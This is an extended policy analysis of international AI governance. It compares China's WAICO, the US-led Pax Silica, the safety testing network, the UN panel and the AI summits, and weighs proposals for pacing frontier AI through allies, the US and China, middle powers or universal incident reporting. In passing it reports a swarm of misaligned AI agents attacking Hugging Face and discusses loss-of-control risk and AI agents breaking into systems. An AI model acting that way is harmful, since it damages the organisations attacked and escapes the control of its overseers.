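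Any state can join WAICO, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European office that follows standard-setting in China. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Sytnik (2026) explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that each member has one vote in the Council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 votes will be enough. China could not block a decision alone, and neither could the United States if it joined. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, still asks whether the organisation will give developing countries more technological strength or mainly extend Chinese influence. China hosts the headquarters, and most of the other members have limited AI capabilities.

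The agreement covers only civilian uses of AI and names safety among its aims, but in general terms. SESEC lists three priorities: training and joint research for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the United Nations. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) also lists more consistent technical standards, compatible systems and open-source software. None of these priorities commits a member to test a frontier model, withhold a dangerous one or report an incident. Such a commitment would have little effect unless China applied it to its own developers, because few other members have developers near the frontier.

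Most members probably joined for other reasons. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) describes a June study that compared WAICO with 15 existing bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. Spread evenly over the 37 other signatories, that comes to 27 places a year each, and the offer extends to developing countries outside WAICO, so the training alone is a modest reason to join. Russia, which has its own language models, hopes membership will help it sell AI abroad, according to Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko.

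### Small circles and circles of friends

Chinese officials often criticise "small circles", meaning groups that shut other countries out. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which China (2025) resubmitted to a UN commission on science and technology, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. At WAICO's launch Xi warned against "overstretching" the idea of national security. Chinese state media used a warmer phrase for China's own organisation in the title of CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026).

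Outsiders have described WAICO much as China describes American groups. aicentral calls it an alliance of "non-Western nations", and Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* calls it an alliance to counter American dominance. Nothing reported about the agreement obliges members to help one another in a war, so it is not an alliance in the strict sense. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country has joined. But the entry rule allowed those governments to sign, so their absence looks like their own choice. In November, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would welcome more members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

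An open organisation can still become a bloc. If WAICO's members bought Chinese chips, ran Chinese models and wrote Chinese standards into law, they would be aligned across several fields even if no one had refused the United States entry. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

### Pax Silica and the American export programme

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded Pax Silica. Stanciuc reports that 25 governments had signed its declaration by mid-August 2026. The group covers everything from raw minerals to finished chips. Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a non-binding framework that encourages members to cooperate on investment, supply chains and export controls and to depend less on strategic rivals. Members get access to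 shared investments in AI projects. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals at the group's second summit in June.

The State Department has drafted a letter to those 35 governments saying that membership of Pax Silica could not coexist with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A US official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". It does not name China or WAICO, and in mid-August it was undated and unsent. If the United States sent the letter and acted on it, signing a non-binding declaration would in practice carry a considerable obligation.

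Buyers in the American AI export programme sign contracts and do not have to join an organisation. President Trump ordered the programme in July 2025 to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and the government helps those it selects with finance and diplomacy.

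Neither Pax Silica nor the export programme does much for frontier safety. The order requires each export package to include security measures for its models and systems. These measures help protect a foreign hospital from hackers, but they do not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The four questions applied to both sides

The table applies the four questions for judging a group to WAICO and Pax Silica.

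| Question | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Does entry depend on political alignment or on a stated criterion? | Stated criterion: any state may join | Mostly alignment: members are partners that Washington trusts |
| Is an obvious rival shut out? | No: the United States could join but has not | Yes in effect: the group exists partly to reduce dependence on China |
| Do members owe one another anything against that rival? | No | Nothing binding, though the draft letter asks members to avoid rival initiatives |
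| Is the common work tied to measures that deny the rival technology? | No | Yes: members cooperate on export controls |

By these four tests, Pax Silica looks much more like a bloc than WAICO does. This is partly because the United States leads in advanced chips and can deny them to China, while China gains more customers and influence by letting everyone in. China has also used its control of critical minerals as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States, although it did so outside WAICO. WAICO's good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how China behaves elsewhere.

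Pax Silica is not a safety group, so its exclusiveness would matter less if outsiders could tell it apart from the testing network, as some Chinese specialists apparently can. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) with mostly Chinese contributors, criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. But it also lists the testing network among American contributions to AI governance, next to NIST's guidance on managing risk, and does not complain there that China is outside it. The study appeared a month before Pax Silica's launch, and one of its two leaders works at Cambridge, so it may not reflect what Chinese officials think now.

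### Who belongs to what

The table lists the 37 WAICO signatories named by SESEC, a selection of Pax Silica's members, and the whole testing network.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| WAICO | **Asia and Russia:** Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam. **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia. **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela. **Europe and the Caucasus:** Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |
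| Pax Silica | **Founders:** Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States. **Later members include:** India, Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Testing network | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |

At least six of the testing network's ten members belong to Pax Silica, the same six that signed the November declaration on AI supply chains. Only Kenya belongs to both the testing network and WAICO. As of mid-August, Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew to be in both WAICO and Pax Silica. No country is known to belong to all three.

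The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) names Qatar and Egypt among WAICO's founders, which would put Qatar in both groups, but this is probably a mistake. SESEC's list already has 29 founders without them, and Reuters would have had to miss Qatar's dual membership.

### Three states with ties to both sides

#### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its government expects Pax Silica to bring investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing. It wants to help write international standards through WAICO and learn from other members' experience, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* and The Astana Times. It has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office,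 and has proposed a "digital bridge" with China for research and trade.

The main risk for Kazakhstan of belonging to both Pax Silica and WAICO is that the United States will carry out the threat in its draft letter and expel it from Pax Silica. If Kazakhstan values Pax Silica at 10 and WAICO at 4, leaving WAICO would leave it with 10, while staying in both is worth 14 minus 10 times the chance of expulsion. It should therefore stay in both if it thinks that chance is below 40%. Kazakhstan has some protection, because the United States welcomed it partly for its mineral reserves, and expelling it would push those towards China.

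Kazakhstan is most vulnerable in its supply of chips. It plans data centres with a capacity of up to one gigawatt, which would need huge numbers of advanced processors, and the United States can refuse to license exports of American ones. Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 chips in Shanghai that it says can work without American semiconductors, but China needs such chips at home. Kazakhstan could probably replace lost American investment more easily than lost American chips.

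#### Kenya

Kenya was already in the testing network when it signed the WAICO agreement. The network lets Kenyan specialists help develop test methods, and other members gain testers who speak Swahili. WAICO offers Kenya training and a vote. Kenya's two memberships are more compatible than Kazakhstan's, since neither organisation is known to have objected to the other.

Kenya's position could become harder if the network moved from general testing methods to tests for dangerous abilities. Other members might then withhold test questions from Kenya for fear that the questions would reach China through WAICO. The network could reduce that fear by applying the same rules on sensitive material to all members, whatever other groups they belong to. If it quietly left Kenya out of some tests, it would be sorting its members by political alignment.

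#### India

India joined only Pax Silica, in February 2026, but still has access to some of what China offers. Xi promised centres for applying AI in cooperation with BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and India belongs to both. It can take part in these centres without signing anything that conflicts with the American draft letter. But it gives up a vote in WAICO, where Pakistan has one. Staying out is easier for a larger country, because both powers want access to its market whether or not it joins their organisations.

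### How access to models divides countries

For many governments, access to good models matters more than a seat in an organisation. Financial Express reported that analysts interviewed by Reuters distinguished four sources of power in AI: chips, the ability to train models, access to the latest finished models, and influence over standards. US export controls had concentrated on chips and the machines that make them. On 12 June 2026 the government applied the controls to two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it had to restrict access for foreign nationals.

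Unless it exempts allies, a restriction by nationality treats a British or Japanese researcher the same as a Chinese one, even though they come from different camps. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Without an exemption for allies, membership of Pax Silica would not guarantee access to the best American models.

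Foreign governments seem to have said little in public about the June order, though some of their later statements bear on the problem. In Shanghai in July, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to an AI-generated summary by Caixin Global (2026). China told a UN meeting on cyber security that every country had the right to choose its own path in digital technology. Kanishka Narayan's warning about British dependence came only in the autumn and concerned a separate American request.

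WAICO launched five weeks after the order, but China had proposed it a year earlier, so it did not originate as a reply to the order. The order may still have made China's offer more attractive. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Stanciuc, citing Hugging Face, reports over three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama in 2026. These counts include repeated and automated downloads, so they exaggerate the number of users, but the gap is very large.

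China may not stay so open. Outlook Business reports that the country has been considering limiting foreign access to some of its advanced models. Countries that have built services on Chinese models would keep the versions they have but might not get later ones. A state that wants to avoid depending on either power therefore needs its own people who can run and adapt models, which is a good reason to accept training from both.

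Limits on access also make joint testing harder. A tester in Nairobi who cannot use an American model cannot check its safeguards. If each power let only its own citizens use its best models, the testing network and any Chinese counterpart could only exchange methods and jointly test older or open models.

### The summits and what they gave up

The AI summits have tried to bring everyone together. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea, France and India. The table shows how the two rivals responded and what was given up at each summit.

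| Summit | The United States and China | What the hosts gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Both signed | The declaration named severe dangers but set no duty to test or withhold a model |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The United States signed the ministers' statement; China attended but did not sign | China's signature, in return for a promise to work on shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | China signed; the United States and Britain refused | Most of the earlier emphasis on severe risks, in favour of access and sustainability |
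| New Delhi, February 2026 | Both signed | Any firm commitment on frontier models; the text stressed growth, access and voluntary cooperation |

At Bletchley, the first of the summits, governments handled testing separately from the broad declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading developers on a role for governments in testing new models. The testing network later grew out of that smaller group.

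Summit declarations attracted more signatories as their commitments became weaker. The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories, counting the European Union, and the New Delhi declaration had more than 80, including some international organisations. The ministers at Seoul went furthest on substance, saying they would try to identify when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign their statement.

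Paris is the exception, because the United States and Britain did not accept even a softer text. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. One rival or its close partner may therefore reject a text as too weak on security while another objects to any regulation, in which case no wording will satisfy both.

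The United States signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit, but its delegation also rejected global governance of AI. India joined Pax Silica, a supply-chain group, during the same week. States could take part in both the summit and Pax Silica, largely because the declaration committed its signatories to little.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Every country has a seat at the United Nations without needing an invitation. The General Assembly's resolution *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), passed by consensus in August 2025, set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They review evidence but may not tell governments what to do, and their work excludes military AI. In February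 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour. Two American academics still serve on the panel, as do two Chinese experts.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The American delegation argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The meeting let smaller countries present their views, but it could not bind the two governments.

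António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai later that month that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He also urged governments to recognise one another's standards for testing models, according to Caixin Global. Mutual recognition would be a practical project for a forum that includes both rivals, and it would not require either to reveal its most sensitive tests. But the UN panel cannot make a developer submit a model. Its experts have to rely on published research and whatever companies and governments agree to show them, and the most capable models are the hardest for outsiders to examine before release.

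## Proposals for who should join first

Some researchers and executives propose starting with far fewer countries than the United Nations forums include and adding more later. They disagree about whether the first members should be the United States and its allies, the United States and China, or a group of middle powers. Others would open an agreement to every country from the start and ask less of each. No group of governments has fully carried out any of these plans, so the assumptions behind them remain largely untested.

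### Ways to make a group look less like a bloc

Whoever founds a group, five design features could make it less alarming to a country outside it.

| Feature | What an outsider could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published entry criteria | Whether every state that meets them gets in | A rival may meet them only on paper |
| Observer seats | What the members discuss and decide | Members may move sensitive talks elsewhere |
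| Neutral host | Who controls the staff, the venue and the visas | The host has no authority over the main developers |
| Separation from export controls | Whether test results or membership affect export licences | The same governments still run both |
| Parallel national pledges | Whether each government keeps its own promise | Nobody has agreed to be inspected |

Governments have used some of these approaches before. The Arctic Council gave China an observer seat in 2013, although China has no Arctic territory. In autumn 1991, President Bush announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without negotiating a treaty. Parallel pledges are quick to make, and neither side has to join the other's organisation. But the 1991 pledges included no inspections, and the United States later accused Russia of failing to keep some of its promises.

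### Allies first

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a detailed plan in which agreements with adversaries come last. An International AI Agency would grow out of the testing network and the AI summits, and would check each country's regulation of frontier developers against a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and their companies would also train frontier models together, starting with a pilot project and gradually absorbing the remaining projects.

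The plan depends on four premises:

- Frontier training will keep needing huge amounts of computing power. Belfield expected that a run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, and he concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found a cheaper way.
- The allies can control the supply of chips, because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies.
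- Other countries would trust a joint project more than one run by a single company or state.
- An adversary would still be willing to bargain after the allies had built up their lead.

The last premise is the most doubtful. A rival would probably see both a benefit and a risk in the plan. The chip agreement offers it something if certification really depends only on its own regulation. But the joint training project pools the allies' talent and computing power, and the rival has no assurance about what they would do with the result.

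#### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, brought a similar order of steps to a much larger audience. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He did not call for a halt to training. His plan has three steps:

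1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

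Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order, so his plan lists allies first but does not strictly require starting with them.

Amodei wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation, but that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He argued that projects linked to the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies were preventing, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his conclusion that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) describes four levels of possible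 cooperation with China in his essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated his support for pursuing safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the new incident channel.

Chips matter so much to this plan because slowing down uses up the American lead. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If they work at half speed while Chinese developers work at full speed, the lead is gone after 16 months, and American AI is eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. If they stop completely, the lead is gone after eight months. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, which would require a longer lead. Chip controls could help provide one, but they are also the part of the plan Beijing is least likely to forgive.

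#### Beijing's response

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Although Amodei holds no public office, China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

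Chinese researchers made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Some Americans also distrusted Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

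Most of these replies attack the terms of the essay and leave safety cooperation open. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI, and within two weeks his government had agreed to the incident channel, which had no conditions about chips. This is only weak evidence that a narrower offer would have been better received, because the two governments had been planning their talks since May. Beijing's suspicion also predates Amodei's essay. On the day it appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

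#### Whether the lead is long enough

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This resembles Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear testing, except that the first concession would be very large and China could not easily verify it.

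Supporters of starting with allies can reply that the early steps would cause little delay. In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may be used to improve later ones. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though he stresses the uncertainty. A lead of six or eight months would be long enough to absorb that delay. This reply works for modest measures, but anyone who believes that making AI safe will take years has to bring China in much earlier.

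#### What China would need to see

Embedded evaluators could satisfy allied governments that a company was keeping its commitments. The Chinese government would have less reason to believe them, especially if they came from METR, the American organisation that Amodei gave as an example. Adding staff from an institute in Singapore or another state with ties to both sides would help somewhat.

Limits on the speed of progress are harder to check. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. An evaluator inside the building could tell the difference, but China would have to admit evaluators too.

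Changing the entry rule would probably do more to reassure China than changing the tone. Amodei limits the second step to companies in democratic countries, which is a test of political alignment. The allies could instead admit any country whose developers accept outside testing. That testing might cover the four risks in a proposal Amodei made in June. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) says the proposal would let governments block a model if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. The first three also appear in official Chinese documents, so a Chinese developer could in principle pass.

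In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that putting export controls first in a proposed partnership gives up room to negotiate. Falcucci does not dispute that the controls may be sound, but would start from what both sides stand to lose.

### The two leading powers first

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose starting with an agreement between the United States and China, the step that the allied plan leaves until last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. In their view,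 a country that stopped development alone would gain little, because a Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in around six months. If the two countries stopped but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two powers would therefore have to agree first and then bring in everyone else, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if that failed, by imposing sanctions.

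The draft agreement sets limits on the computing power used to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOPs | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOPs | No approval or monitoring |

These limits are severe. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOPs, a hundredth of the threshold that South Korea and China have used to select models for scrutiny. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so its developer could not train it again under the ban. People could keep using existing models.

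#### How the two would check on each other

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing AI chips, and the parties would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could reduce the number of visits.

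The agreement also restricts some research, because counting chips does not account for better methods that get more out of the same computing power. If training became twice as efficient every year, after three years a run at the limit would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs today, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. The agreement relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions. This is its weakest point for trust, because each side knows that a government can hide a small research team much more easily than a data centre.

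Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will to sign, which is the most serious objection to the plan. President Trump has rejected much milder limits, and the agreement would end the American lead in AI. Inspections could also leak sensitive information. They reply that racing is more dangerous, and that governments should have a text ready in case some event changes their minds. They also propose moving to the full agreement gradually, in stages. This would let each side stop if the other cheated, but the order of the stages matters, because China would probably see a request to reveal its chips as spying if the Americans offered nothing comparable at the same stage.

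#### How everyone else would see it

China would have less reason to call the agreement a bloc, since it would sit with the United States on the Executive Council that governs it. Other countries might well object. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that if Washington and Beijing lead, the rest of the world will have less influence over the rules. India or France would face chip controls, sanctions and possibly the forcible disruption of a forbidden project, under terms that the United States and China had written.

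Scher and colleagues leave room to add members to the council, though they want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. Published criteria for a seat would make the promise of later membership more credible. Observer seats would let other governments see how the two powers used their authority, and a neutral country could host the technical body that runs inspections. The agreement can't be separated from export controls because it depends on controlling chips, but it could at least apply the same chip rules to American and Chinese buyers.

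### Middle powers first

Some middle powers would rather not wait for the United States or China. One option is to build frontier AI together, much as 12 European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do physics research that none could afford alone. The members would have to raise enough money and agree on where to spend it. Belfield put the cumulative investment behind a frontier training run in 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars. The project would also add another developer to the race, which the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests usually makes it more dangerous. A joint laboratory that worked on testing and safeguards for other countries' models would avoid most of that risk and cost far less.

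Verification among the members would be fairly easy because their staff would work in the same buildings. Outsiders would want to know whether the laboratory was approaching the frontier, so it could report its largest training runs and invite American and Chinese observers.

The more forceful option is a coalition that restricts trade with any power that refuses to limit its AI. This assumes that the members control goods both powers need, that they would keep up the pressure despite the cost to themselves, and that both powers would rather accept limits than lose the trade. The Netherlands makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, Japan supplies essential chipmaking materials, and South Korea makes many of the world's memory chips. The European Union also has a market that few companies would give up.

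Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues that middle powers lack the influence such a plan needs. The Dutch machines contain light sources made in California, which gives Washington leverage over their export. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly foreigners can lose access to the best models. Even without retaliation, a coalition could fail if one supplier were tempted into a separate deal. If the plan needed eight suppliers to hold firm and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, it would have a 43% chance of working.

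It would also be difficult to threaten both powers equally. The Netherlands already refuses to sell its most advanced machines to China, so a threat to withhold them would affect the American supply chain but not China. Threatening to withhold older machines would do the reverse. Whichever power lost more would probably conclude that the coalition had taken the other's side. To look even-handed, members would have to publish one standard for both, choose similarly severe penalties, and lift them as soon as a neutral inspector confirmed compliance. That inspector would need access to American and Chinese data centres, which neither power has offered to a group of smaller states.

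The best reply to Leicht is that middle powers can ask for less than a limit on development, which they may be unable to force. They can require developers to report incidents as a condition of selling AI services to their governments, which developers could easily do. They can also draft texts and host talks, as the neutral states did at Helsinki. None of this requires the kind of power that Leicht says they lack.

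### Everyone from the start

An agreement open to all countries can impose only duties that nearly every government will accept. The nuclear accident convention of 1986 is an encouraging precedent. Governments adopted it five months after Chernobyl, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed on the first day. It obliges a state to warn others of an accident whose radiation might cross borders. An AI version might require each country to name a contact point and report serious incidents that could affect others.

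The argument for starting with a duty to report incidents is that accidents threaten everyone, that governments give up little by sending a warning, and that those which have kept a small promise will find a larger one easier. The obvious objection is that governments may never go beyond small promises, yet claim to have dealt with the problem. Supporters can point to the Montreal Protocol, which its members tightened after joining. But the protocol had a definite limit to tighten, and a duty to report incidents does not limit anyone's AI development.

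Verification could be minimal, because victims often notice accidents that a government fails to report. Workers at a Swedish power station detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident. If an AI agent broke into an organisation's systems, the organisation could publish what it found, although tracing the agent to a developer would be harder than tracing radiation to a reactor. This check would miss an accident that stayed inside a laboratory.

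#### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text.

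The signatories wrote that society may "need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

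Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had American politics in mind. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few published rules. The vague wording also leaves open who should join first. The US government could respond by working with its allies, approaching China or proposing a project at the United Nations.

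A Chinese official would probably resent this request less than Amodei's essay, because it names no rival and does not mention chips. The official might still notice that the signatories worked for American companies and had asked the American government to lead. Washington could make the effort seem less American by asking a neutral country to host the work and by inviting Chinese developers before settling the agenda. Both countries would need to test the tools, since a verification method that only Americans had examined would be of little use to China. If Beijing did not want to join an American initiative, the two governments could fund the same research separately and publish the results, as a form of parallel pledge.

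### The case for accepting a bloc

A group that looks like a bloc may still be worth having if the alternative is an agreement too weak to reduce risk much. Suppose 20 developers are equally likely to cause a disaster. An open agreement covers all of them but cuts each one's risk by only 5%. A strict agreement among allies covers 12 and cuts their risk by half, which lowers the total risk by 30%. The open agreement would be safer only if exclusion raised the risk from the other eight by more than 62.5%. Nobody knows how strongly a real rival would react, so people who agree about everything else can reasonably disagree about blocs. The case for a bloc also depends on its agreement being strict, because allies who only compared test methods would alarm the rival and gain little safety.

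The other argument is about bargaining power. In a paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic claims that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is more willing to bargain. He thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

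Pressure of this kind works only if compliance ends it. Suppose chip controls harm China by 2 units and accepting safety limits would harm it by 1. If accepting the limits ends the controls, China ends up 1 unit better off. If the controls stay either way, accepting leaves it 1 unit worse off. Belfield's chip agreement could, in principle, offer China a way out of the controls. Amodei's plan gives it much less reason to comply, because he would keep the controls while seeking cooperation. He would keep them because selling China the chips would shorten the lead he wants to use for safety work, but a government cannot keep the controls permanently and also offer to lift them in exchange for compliance.

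Waiting to bargain from a position of strength could also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the American advantage became lasting. Allies forming a bloc would therefore have to tell China early what it could do to join, while it still had time to choose that over confrontation.
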